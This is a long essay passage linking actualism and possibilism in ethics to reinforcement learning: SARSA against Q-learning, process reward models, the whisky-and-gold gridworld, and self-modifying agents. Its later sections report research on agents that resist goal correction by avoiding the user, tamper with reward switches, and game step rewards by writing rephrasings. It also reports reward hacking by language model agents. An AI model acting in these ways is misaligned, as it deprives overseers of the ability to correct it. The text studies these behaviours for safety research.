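If self-control is an imperfect skill and the translator would finish the leaflet with probability p, accepting is worth 10p on average. Declining is worth 6, so accepting is better only when p is above 0.6.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If b is the value of finishing, d the value of declining and w the value of failing, then accepting is better when

p > (d − w) / (b − w).

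| Finish (b) | Decline (d) | Fail (w) | Accept if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 6 | −1,000 | 0.996 |

In the third case, even a very unreliable translator should try, because there is almost nothing to lose. In White's example of this kind, Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he went in to confess, he would probably turn around and leave without saying a word. But confessing matters a great deal and a failed attempt would do little harm, so he may still have good reason to go in.

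White associates this approach with Frank Jackson's later work, but thinks that a simple expected-value calculation would excuse Pierre too easily. To see the difference, suppose that 4 of the 6 comes from the patients getting a less skilled translation and 2 from the translator's free weekend. If White's test excludes the weekend, the translator should accept when 10p is above 4, so the threshold falls to 0.4. If she has an even chance of finishing, she should decline on the simple calculation but accept on White's test.

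### What a decision does to the odds

The translator's probability of finishing, p, may depend partly on how she decides, although the discussion so far has treated it as a fact she can look up. Suppose she would finish with probability 0.3 if she accepted casually, and with probability 0.8 if she first made a firm decision to finish. Accepting casually is then worth 3, accepting with a firm decision is worth 8, and declining is worth 6, so the best option is to accept with a firm decision. If she declined because people like her finish only three jobs in ten, she would be relying on a forecast that she could have changed. Securitists make a similar point when they ask which plans an agent's present intentions would bring about.

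However, feeling firm about a decision doesn't by itself raise the odds of carrying it out. If the translator's firm decisions have also failed seven times in ten, 0.3 is the figure to use. Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible for Procrastinate simply to redouble her resolve, because other people would be harmed if she failed again. Procrastinate should find a way to make herself write the review, perhaps by raising the stakes for herself, or else decline.

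Immerman, in *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, reaches a stricter conclusion from two principles about higher-order duties. Under the first, anyone who ought to do something also ought to *ensure* that they do it. Procrastinate might ensure that she writes the review by promising to give a lot of money to a charity she loathes if she doesn't. If nothing she can do now would ensure that she writes it, she has no duty to write it and shouldn't accept. The second principle concerns taking on a duty, and Immerman uses it to argue that she should accept only if she can fully commit herself to writing. Both principles rightly require her to consider *how* she would accept. But requiring her to ensure success seems too demanding when she can only make it more likely. Someone who could raise her chance of finishing to 0.8, but no higher, can't ensure that she finishes, yet accepting would still be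 worth 8 against 6.

Sometimes a forecast changes the probability of what it predicts. Suppose the translator works hard if she expects to finish, which gives her a 0.8 probability of finishing, and loses heart if she doesn't, which lowers it to 0.3. Either forecast would then be accurate if she believed it. She can't choose between them from her past record alone, because which one is accurate depends partly on what she decides now. Artificial agents that forecast their own actions can face the same problem.

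Acting on a forecast of failure can also make the failure more likely. White describes Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably relapse and would then save about $10. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, and throwing the pack away raises her chance of success by one percentage point, then throwing it away is worth $100, which is more than the $10 she might save. White suspects that her reasoning is objectionable even apart from the arithmetic, because she is acting against her own effort to quit, but he is unsure whether this calls for a separate rule.

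### An open future

Some philosophers use probabilities as a convenient way to describe an agent who doesn't know what she would do. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman argue for the stronger claim that there is no fact yet about what she would freely do, only a probability between 0 and 1. In their view, if it were already true today that the translator will give up next week, the matter would be settled and giving up would not be up to her. So if she is free, "she will finish" and "she will give up" are both false until the time comes.

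Under their probabilism, an agent ought to take whichever immediate free act has the highest expected value. So the translator ought to accept if p is above 0.6 and decline if it is below. If she is certain to give up, she isn't free to finish, so she ought to decline and has no unmet duty to finish. Cohen and Timmerman say that probabilism explains why actualism seems right when failure would be a disaster and possibilism seems right when there is little to lose.

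The claim about freedom is controversial. Jackson and Pargetter held that a professor who would not write a review still has the power to write it. If they are right, facts about what people would do don't take away their freedom. But one can accept the expected-value rule without the claim about freedom, as Jackson does.

Probabilism also still allows the excuse that troubled actualists. Cohen and Timmerman argue that an agent who is *certain* to fail has no excuse to make, because she can't do any better. But a translator with a 0.2 chance of finishing is free to finish, and her unreliability still releases her from the duty to accept the job, while a colleague with a 0.7 chance has to take it.

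Michael Zimmerman's possibilism also uses expected value but applies it to whole plans. The translator asks what it would be worth to both accept and finish, given her uncertainty about everything else. If there is an even chance that the clinic will close before using the leaflet, the plan is worth 5, and she ought to decline. If the clinic is sure to use the leaflet, the plan is worth 10, and she ought to accept even if her chance of finishing is one in a hundred. Zimmerman can again appeal to control, since she controls whether she finishes but not whether the clinic closes. This answers the excuse, but a translator with a one-in-a-hundred chance of finishing who followed the advice would leave the patients with nothing 99 times out of 100.

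In the 1950s, Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time, so that they abandon their earlier plans. Economists call such a planner naive if she expects to follow each new plan, and sophisticated if she predicts the change and either binds herself in advance or chooses the best plan that she will actually follow. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that this foresight can help or hurt. Suppose that two people value anything in the future at half its worth, and that the films on the next four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each has to miss one film to write a report. The naive planner keeps putting it off and misses the best film, while the sophisticated planner foresees this and writes the report in the second week. If each instead has a ticket for only one film, the naive planner means to wait for the last one but gives in and goes in the third week.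 The sophisticated planner knows that if she waited, she would go the very next week, to a film worth only 2.5 to her today, so she goes at once and sees the worst film.

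## Walking beside a cliff: SARSA and Q-learning

A learning program that always took the action it rated highest might never discover that another action was better, so programmers usually make it act at random some of the time. In the most common scheme, called ε-greedy, the learner takes its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε, where the exploration rate ε is usually small, say 0.1. Otherwise it picks at random from all the available actions, including the one it rates highest. Like O'Donoghue and Rabin's planners, an ε-greedy learner will sometimes depart from the course it rates best, and it can either account for those departures when it estimates the value of an action or ignore them.

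The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), compares an algorithm of each kind on a grid four squares high and twelve wide. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and moves up, down, left or right until it reaches the goal in the bottom right corner. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each move brings a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff brings −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Later rewards count in full, and ε stays at 0.1.

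The shortest route goes up one square, eleven squares to the right along the edge of the cliff, and down one square to the goal, for a total of 13 moves and a reward of −13. Q-learning, the off-policy algorithm, learns this route. SARSA, the on-policy algorithm, learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. Yet SARSA collects more reward while learning. In Sutton and Barto's graph of 500 trips, SARSA settles at around −25 per trip and Q-learning at around −50, because random moves keep sending the Q-learner over the edge. Zhong, in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, also found that SARSA took extra steps to keep away from the cliff.

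### One update beside the edge

Both algorithms keep a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each square. After every move they shift the estimate for that move part of the way toward a target. The step size, α, sets how far. SARSA's rule is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where a′ is the action the learner actually takes in the next square. (The name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning's rule is

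Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)],

where the maximum is over all the actions b that the learner could take in the next square.

Suppose the table already holds the correct values for a learner that never slips, and the learner is on an edge square eight moves from the goal. The estimate for moving right is −8. In the next square, the estimates are −7 for right, −9 for up, −9 for left and −113 for down, since a fall carries a penalty of 100 and the learner must then repeat the whole 13-move trip. The learner moves right and receives −1. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the new estimate for that move depends on the algorithm and on what the learner does next.

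| Next move | Chance | SARSA's target | SARSA's new estimate | Q-learning's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.925 | −1 − 7 = −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Up or left | 0.05 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −8.2 | −8 |
| Down, over the cliff | 0.025 | −1 − 113 = −114 | −18.6 | −8 |

Q-learning's estimate stays at −8 in every row because its target always uses the −7. Q-learning still learns from a fall, but the fall lowers only its estimate for the move down. SARSA also lowers its estimate for the move right that came before, since that move put the learner where a slip could send it over the edge. On later trips, the lower estimate spreads back to earlier squares until moving up looks better than continuing along the edge.

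### What the edge costs

With ε at 0.1 and four moves to choose from, the chance of any particular random move is 0.1/4, or 0.025. The shortest route has eleven squares from which one wrong move leads over the cliff: the ten directly above it and the starting square, where the wrong move is to the right. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.975¹¹, or about 0.76, so roughly one attempt in four ends in a fall.

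A learner that fails on 24% of its attempts will fall about 0.24/0.76 = 0.32 times per completed trip, losing 32 points. The 13 moves of the route and a few wasted ones bring the total loss to just under 50, close to what Sutton and Barto's graph shows for Q-learning.

Walking one row higher takes two extra moves, 15 in all, and removes nearly all of the danger. The starting square is still dangerous, but after that a fall requires at least two bad moves. The chance that two particular moves in a row are both random moves down is 0.025², or one in 1,600.

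The detour is better than the edge when ε is above roughly 0.0075. A fall reduces the score by about 106 points on average, counting the ground lost, and the detour avoids ten squares that each carry an ε/4 chance of falling. Walking along the edge therefore loses about 265ε more points to falls but saves 2 points in moves. At smaller values of ε, even a learner that allowed for its own slips would do better to walk along the edge.

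Which learner does better also depends on whether they keep exploring after training. If the programmers switch exploration off and have each program take its highest-rated moves, the Q-learner will finish in 13 moves without falling. The SARSA learner will still take its detour, because its estimates, which were right while it was exploring, still account for random steps off the cliff that it no longer takes.

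### Expected SARSA

SARSA's updates are noisy. In the example, the same move right can leave the estimate at −8 or push it down to −18.6, depending on a random choice the learner makes afterwards. *Expected SARSA* removes this noise by averaging over the next actions, weighted by how likely the learner is to take each one:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ Σ π(b|s′)Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)].

In the square beside the cliff, the average is 0.925 × (−7) + 0.05 × (−9) + 0.025 × (−113) = −9.75. The target is therefore −10.75, and the new estimate is −8.275 whatever the learner does next. SARSA's new estimates in the table also average −8.275.

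In the cliff-walking task, the only randomness comes from the learner's choice of moves, so Expected SARSA can use a step size of 1 without doing worse in the long run. Sutton and Barto report that ordinary SARSA does well in the long run only with a small step size, which slows its early learning. Expected SARSA keeps SARSA's advantage over Q-learning on this task and takes only a little more computation.

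The weights π(b|s′) can differ from the learner's actual behavior. If the highest-rated action gets all the weight while the learner keeps exploring, the sum equals the maximum, and Expected SARSA becomes Q-learning. The two algorithms therefore differ only in their forecast of the next action.

### When exploration fades

The difference between SARSA and Q-learning on the cliff disappears if the learner's rate of exploration gradually falls toward zero. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that SARSA then reaches the best policy, as Q-learning does, under two conditions. The learner must never stop trying every action in every state, and its choices must come closer and closer to always taking the highest-rated action.

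A learner can meet both conditions by setting ε to c/n on its nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The exploration rate then shrinks toward zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the learner will try each action infinitely often. If ε shrank like 1/n² instead, the sum would be finite, and the learner might stop trying a good action after a few unlucky results.

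The proof treats SARSA as Q-learning with an error. SARSA's target equals Q-learning's plus an error term, γ[Q(s′,a′) − max Q(s′,b)], which is zero when the next action is the highest-rated one and negative otherwise. As exploration fades, the average error shrinks to zero, and the two algorithms converge to the same values. The result requires suitably shrinking step sizes and a lookup table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, so it doesn't cover the neural networks that most current systems use.

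Singh and colleagues also studied learners that never stop exploring. For a family of exploration rules that includes ε-greedy with a fixed ε, they proved that SARSA finds the best policy *given that exploration*, while Q-learning in general does not. In their three-state example, one action is worth 75.8 to a learner that doesn't explore, and the other is worth 74.9. If the learner acts at random half the time, the first falls to 58.6 and the second to 58.8, so the ranking flips. This happens because, as on the cliff, the first action leads to a state where a random move loses a lot of reward.

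Permanent exploration is meant to let a learner adapt if the world changes. But the proof requires the step size to shrink to zero, so in the long run the learner would keep losing reward to exploration without learning anything from it. Singh and colleagues admit that this is "somewhat self-contradictory".

### Slips that nobody chooses

Q-learning values a step as a possibilist would, and SARSA values it as an actualist would. SARSA earns about −25 per trip and Q-learning about −50. A possibilist has no reason to recommend walking along the cliff's edge to this learner, so SARSA's better score is not evidence for actualism.

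The learner doesn't choose its slips. The program draws a random number, and the learner's estimates can't affect the result. To prove their result about permanent exploration, Singh and colleagues rewrote the task so that the learner only ranks its possible moves and a random draw then selects one, with higher-ranked moves more likely. In the rewritten task the slips are part of the environment, and the best policy open to the learner is the detour. A possibilist such as Michael Zimmerman, who thinks that what matters is what an agent controls, can therefore recommend the detour too. Possibilists and actualists disagree only about lapses the agent could freely avoid, and the learner can't avoid its slips.

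The slips are also much rarer than Professor Procrastinate's. Suppose an ε-greedy learner faces the translation task, where finishing is worth 10, declining 6 and giving up 0. After accepting, it can either finish or give up, so with ε at 0.1, once trained, it finishes 95% of the time. SARSA values accepting at 9.5 and Q-learning at 10, so both rate it above declining. SARSA would rate declining higher only if ε were above 0.8. Apart from its random moves, a SARSA learner takes whichever action it rates highest at each step, so it has nothing like Procrastinate's settled habit of not writing reviews.

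Exploration also has a purpose, unlike Procrastinate's lapses. By sometimes trying an action that seems inferior, the learner finds out whether it is. Programmers accept the falls to get that information.

Neither algorithm is a theory of duty. Q-learning's estimate of −13 for the edge route is correct for a learner that never slips, although the actual learner does slip and scores much worse.

The nearest counterpart to SARSA with permanent exploration may be securitism, since both look for the best course among those the agent will really follow through. But securitists count plans as unavailable because of the agent's future choices, and SARSA lowers the value of the edge because of chance. (A human operator who repeatedly interrupts a learner is a different source of departures from its plan, and affects SARSA and Q-learning differently, as the section on a robot in the rain explains.)

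### Two meanings of "on-policy"

People who train language models also talk about on-policy learning, but they often use the term to describe where the training data come from. When a model solves a problem step by step, the state is the problem together with the steps so far, the action is the next step, and the policy is the model itself. Training is called on-policy if the model learns from answers it has just written, and off-policy if the answers come from people, other models or an older version of the same model. SARSA and Q-learning differ instead in whose later behaviour determines the value of a step.

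*VeriLogic* (2026) illustrates the usual meaning. The current model writes several answers to each logic problem, the proof checker Lean 4 checks the proofs in them, and training uses the results to update the model.

The source of the data matters because a model can learn to do well in conditions it won't meet in use. *RAISE* (2026), which trains models to write rules about who may access what, discusses this risk for problems that a model rarely solves without help. Developers can add a hint to the prompt so that some answers succeed, but training on the hinted prompt improves how the model performs *with* hints. To correct for the mismatch, the paper describes reweighting each word fragment in a hinted answer. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same idea, which they call *importance sampling*. If an action is twice as likely under the policy one wants to learn about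 as under the policy that produced the data, it counts double.

A method can collect its data on-policy without using the model's own continuations to value anything. *PRO-CUA* (2026) trains models to operate websites. The current model visits the pages and proposes several next actions for each, which the system doesn't carry out. A separate grading model uses the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot to judge whether each proposal would move the task forward. The score doesn't directly depend on what the trained model would do afterwards.

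By contrast, *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) judges a change by how well the existing behaviour follows it up. A language model proposes new pieces for a program that plays Craftax. To test a piece, the system starts from a saved moment in the game, runs the piece once and then lets the old program carry on. The piece scores higher if the old program completes the goal more often afterwards. A promising piece that the old program couldn't follow up would score badly, as an actualist would expect.

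This way of testing moves is much older than language models. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) traces it through methods that continue every candidate move with the same base policy, methods that train on an expert's continuations, and methods that use continuations from both an expert and the learner.

### Scoring a half-finished solution

Most mathematics training for language models rewards only the final answer. If a twelve-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the reward doesn't identify which step went wrong. Developers therefore train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step. Human labels for every step are expensive, so a common shortcut is to stop after a step, have the model complete the solution many times, and count the share of completions that reach the right answer. This share estimates Q^π, the value of the step under the model's own policy. As with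 SARSA, mistakes the model makes later lower the estimated value of earlier steps. *FunPRM* (2026) uses the same estimate for code, treating whole functions as steps.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that this score confuses how good the step is with how promising the solution already was. Suppose one step lowers a very promising half-finished solution's chance of success by 0.05, and another step raises a less promising solution's chance by 0.20. A search that keeps whichever solution now has the higher chance may keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one. Setlur and colleagues therefore score the *change* in the chance of success, which is called the advantage in reinforcement learning.

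They also ask whose chance of success to use. If it is the model's own, adding the advantage to ordinary training on final answers achieves nothing, because that training already reinforces steps in proportion to how much they help the model. A different model, which they call a *prover*, can add information. But a very strong prover can solve the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so in both cases the step hardly changes the prover's chance of success.

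One way to make a stronger prover is to let the same model try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the model would succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another.

| Attempts (K) | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
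| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts distinguish the two steps better than one attempt does, but 32 attempts barely distinguish them. In the experiments, which used Google's Gemma 2 models, four attempts also worked best when the smallest model searched for solutions, ahead of two and 32.

Raising K moves the score from something like an actualist's to something like a possibilist's. With K at 1, the score depends on how the model usually continues. As K grows, the score depends more and more on whether the model could succeed at all, until every step from which success is possible scores near 1. Both extremes discard information that would help in choosing between steps. The parallel is loose, because the model draws its attempts at random, and succeeding once in 32 tries is a weaker kind of "could" than Procrastinate's ability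 to sit down and write a review.

The prover need not be stronger than the model it helps. Setlur and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model search for solutions more than the larger model did as its own prover. When they trained 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both. Training with progress scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on final answers alone, and it reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data.

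### Why progress is safer than promise

Crediting a step for what someone else could do with it can backfire, as one of Setlur and colleagues' failed attempts shows. They rewarded a model with a strong prover's chance of success after each step, instead of with the change in that chance. The model learned to write only rephrasings of the question. A rephrasing leaves the strong prover just as able to solve the problem, so each one earns a high score. Ten rephrasings at 0.9 each earn 9 in total, while a correct three-step solution earns at most 3.

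Scoring progress removes this incentive, because a rephrasing scores zero. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally that the advantages of *any* policy can serve as an optimal reward for steps, while raw values can mislead a model. For example, suppose a prover would solve a problem half the time from the start. The progress scores of a correct solution must add up to +0.5, since the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 1, and those of a wrong solution to −0.5, however many steps there are. With a prover that starts at 0.9, the totals are +0.1 and −0.9. In both cases, the correct solution scores exactly 1 more than the wrong one.

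This result is compatible with the finding that very strong and very weak provers don't help, because Jia and colleagues describe which behaviour earns the highest total, while Setlur and colleagues describe how quickly a model can find it. A prover that can recover from anything gives zero for every step before the final answer, then penalizes a wrong answer. Its scores favour the right behaviour but give the model no more information than the final answer would.

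*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for step rewards. Maximizing them is safe only if every action with the highest total step reward from that point on is also among the best for the final outcome. If actions tie for the highest total, the model may settle on one that is worse for the outcome.

### A correct step before a later mistake

All of these scores make the value of a step depend on what comes after it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that a step's correctness doesn't depend on what follows. A correct deduction gets a low score if the model then gets the algebra wrong, while an error gets a high score if the model notices and fixes it.

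The second problem can be worse with models that are good at recovering from mistakes. Xie and colleagues marked a step correct if at least one completion from it reached the right answer, then measured how well these labels agreed with human judgments using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. Labels from a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.698, while those from a general model with 32 billion scored 0.549. The rule is also lenient, since with eight completions, a step from which the model succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of being marked correct.

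To reduce the errors, Xie and colleagues use another language model to look for completions that succeeded only by revising the step in question, and count those as failures. They then train a scoring model on the labels and soften any label that differs strongly from the model's score. On a test of finding mistakes in solutions, the average F1 rose from 30.4 to 57.4 out of 100.

The gain in final answers was smaller. Xie and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each problem and used the scorers to pick one. The scorer trained on the original labels picked a right answer 71.5% of the time, worse than taking the model's single most likely answer (72.7%). The corrected scorer reached 75.9%, barely better than taking the most common of the eight answers (75.8%).

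I don't think this disagreement has a single right answer, because the scores have different uses. A teacher who wants to show a student where a proof went wrong needs to know which steps are correct. Someone deciding which half-finished solution to continue needs to know how the continuation is likely to go, and a correct step doesn't help them much if the model can't follow it up. Setlur and colleagues similarly say that a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to the right answer.

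If the continuation matters, it should come from the agent that will actually continue, or from a similar one. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) saves time by using a small model to complete a larger model's partial solutions. The resulting preferences between steps were about as good as those from the larger model's own completions. But on hard benchmarks, where the small model was much weaker, the larger model had to complete its own solutions.

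The best way to score a half-finished solution also depends on how many solutions the search will complete. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), if the search will commit to one half-finished solution and complete it once, the best score is the chance that the model's continuation will succeed. If the search will instead complete many solutions and combine them, for example by a vote, the value of one more depends on the ones it already has. A half-finished solution with a good chance of success may then add little, because the search already has enough votes for the answer it would produce.

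## Whisky and gold: actions that change how one will act later

In the cliff example, the learner's exploration rate is the same everywhere. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a test in which one of the agent's moves changes that rate. The agent walks across a small grid toward a gold coin. It loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for reaching the coin, which ends the trip. A flask of whisky stands on the direct route. Stepping on it earns 5 points but raises the exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the trip, so nearly all later moves are random. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

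The flask affects the agent much as video games affect Apathetic Andy, who will be more selfish tomorrow if he plays them tonight.

### What the drink is worth

Gallego (2026) used the same task in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* and reported that the detour takes six moves, so it earns 50 − 6 = 44. The direct route takes four moves, because avoiding one square on a straight line adds two. An agent that drank the whisky and then walked straight to the gold would earn 55 − 4 = 51.

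If the flask is next to the starting square and the gold is three squares further on, Q-learning values the drink at 51 points. Stepping on the flask earns 5 − 1 = 4. Q-learning then adds 50 − 3 = 47 for the best moves from there, which lead straight to the gold, however rarely a drunk agent makes them. The estimate therefore includes the 5 points for the whisky but no deduction for its effect on later moves.

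SARSA instead adds the return a drunk agent actually gets. With four possible moves and an exploration rate of 0.9, the agent makes the move it rates highest with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and each of the others with probability 0.225. It walks straight to the gold with probability 0.325³, or about once in 29 trips. If it needs T moves on average after drinking, the return from drinking is 4 + 50 − T, which exceeds the detour's 44 only when T is below 10. On an open floor, the drunk agent would gain about one square every ten moves, so three squares would take about 30 moves. Walls change this figure but don't bring it down to 10, so SARSA learns to take the detour.

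Switching exploration off after training would vindicate Q-learning on the cliff, but it doesn't help here because the drink itself causes the random moves. Still, a possibilist doesn't have to recommend drinking the whisky, just as they don't have to recommend walking along the cliff's edge.

### Tests in 2017 and later

Leike and colleagues expected on-policy algorithms to learn that the whisky leads to poor performance, and off-policy algorithms to miss this. They had two neural network learners, the off-policy Rainbow and the on-policy A2C. A2C has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise, so they compared ordinary Rainbow with a version that used SARSA's update. After a million moves of training, ordinary Rainbow drank the whisky and the SARSA version avoided it.

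To get this result, they also had to turn off one of Rainbow's usual features, which adds up the rewards of several real moves before switching to an estimate of the best continuation. With three real moves in each update, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. This makes sense because each update then includes some of the moves the drunk agent wastes, and those losses add up from one estimate to the next.

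Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy doesn't always predict whether it will drink. In their version, the agent's policy proposes each move, but after the drink something outside the policy often replaces the proposed move with a random one. Two forms of SARSA, both on-policy, differ in which next move they use in their updates. "Virtual Sarsa" uses a move drawn from the policy, and "Empirical Sarsa" uses the move the agent really makes. Langlois and Everitt proved that, under standard conditions, Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning, as if nothing ever replaced a move.

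They tested the algorithms on a smaller grid, where random moves do less harm, so they biased the drunk agent's moves away from the gold. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn more in total, did not. The result depends on whether an algorithm values the drink by the moves that actually follow it. In the 2017 test, the whisky changed the learner's own exploration rate, so the moves its policy picked were the moves it made.

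Gallego's 2026 tests used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and left out its other effect, and the model had to write out all its moves in advance. With fixed instructions, both models kept drinking and earned about 1 point per trip. When the model could instead review the rewards from three trips and rewrite its own instructions, it avoided the whisky after one review and earned about 44 points per trip. The models with fixed instructions failed because they didn't know about the whisky's other effect. Q-learning's failure is more surprising, because it can still rate the drink as harmless after thousands of drunken trips.

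In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the task to four language models without training them on it, and called the task nearly solved. Average scores ranged from 43.81 to 47.87, with GPT-5-mini scoring highest. A trip that avoids the whisky can earn at most 44, so GPT-5-mini must have drunk the whisky on some trips and still reached the gold quickly. It could hardly have done that if nine in ten of its later moves were random. Its score is therefore no evidence that it foresaw the harm, and the drink may not have impaired it at all.

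### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The whisky is one crude way for an agent to change its later behaviour. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that can rewrite its own program. At each step it acts in the world and picks its policy or goal for the next step. They represent a goal as a *utility function*, u, which scores each moment from 0 to 1. The agent adds up these scores, discounting later ones by γ.

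Write π and u for the agent's present policy and goal, and π′ and u′ for the ones it picks for the next step. Let h′ be everything that has happened by the end of the present step, and V the value of what comes after. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action:

- *Hedonistic*: E[u′(h′) + γV^π(h′)], where V also scores each later moment by the goal the agent will have then.
- *Ignorant*: E[u(h′) + γV^π(h′)], where V keeps the present goal and assumes that the present policy will go on choosing.
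- *Realistic*: E[u(h′) + γV^π′(h′)], where V keeps the present goal but assumes that the new policy will choose.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program, and its goal is to earn rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace this goal with one that scores every moment 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's normal play scores 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6. With the new goal, it would have no reason to play well, so its later play would score only 0.1 per step by the old goal.

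| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it | May care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it | Resists correction |

The 10 is the highest possible total, reached by scoring 1 at every step forever. The 1.5 is 0.6 for the present step plus 0.9 for all later steps combined.

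An ignorant agent would also drink the whisky, because it assumes that its sober policy will choose its moves afterward. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment will typically build this kind of agent. The name can mislead because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent could accurately model how it can change and still use the ignorant value function. Such an agent would resemble a possibilist who knows that Professor Procrastinate won't write the review, while the realistic agent is closer to an actualist.

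Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will generally protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later selves share it. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this for realistic agents. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original goal. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so switching to a policy that would act badly after some observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent would not switch. Harmless rewrites remain possible, such as faster code that produces the same choices.

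The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do to it, and that its goal and its beliefs about what it will observe depend only on what it does and observes in the world, not on the rewrites themselves. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that changes what the agent observes, not its goal.

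The whisky case does not meet the first condition, because a learner finds out what the drink does only by drinking it. Leike and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had mostly not explored such cases.

Even when the theorem applies, the agent preserves whatever goal it started with. If the designers got that goal wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the goal to improve as the agent learned, it will want to make itself stop learning. It may also switch off its exploration, since random moves usually lower its expected score. That is the opposite of drinking the whisky, but it could leave the agent with false beliefs about the world that a few random moves would have corrected.

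### Rocks and diamonds

Designers may therefore want an agent that doesn't plan around changes to its goal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat this as a design choice. They start from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of having the agent judge all its possible futures by its current reward function. This removes the hedonistic agent's reason to give itself an easier goal. But if a user later changes the reward function, the agent will pursue something else, and it may undo its earlier work.

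A *TI-considering* agent (TI for "time-inconsistency") takes this into account when it plans. It predicts that its later selves will serve whatever reward function they have then, and it judges the results by its present one. This is the same as the realistic agent. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would control all its later actions and use them to serve its present reward function.

Everitt and colleagues compare them on a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects the mistake if the agent passes. Two squares also act as switches. Stepping on one changes whether rocks count for or against the agent, and the other does the same for diamonds.

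An ordinary reward-maximizing agent uses the switches to make both objects give reward, then collects both. The TI-considering agent leaves the switches alone, but it walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The TI-considering agent avoids the user for the same reason that SARSA avoids the whisky. The direct route past the user saves some moves, but an agent that took it would then act in a way that scores badly by its present standard. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will still be pushing rocks afterwards, so it treats passing the user as only a shorter route.

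These results also assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not the choice of reward function itself. Under these two assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. If the reward function also carries no information about what will happen next in the world, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence it is to preserve it. These assumptions can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

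### Protection and correction

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Suppose the reward function were already correct and one of the switches lay on the agent's direct route. The TI-considering agent would walk around the switch, while the TI-ignoring agent would step on it and might spend the rest of the trip collecting the wrong things.

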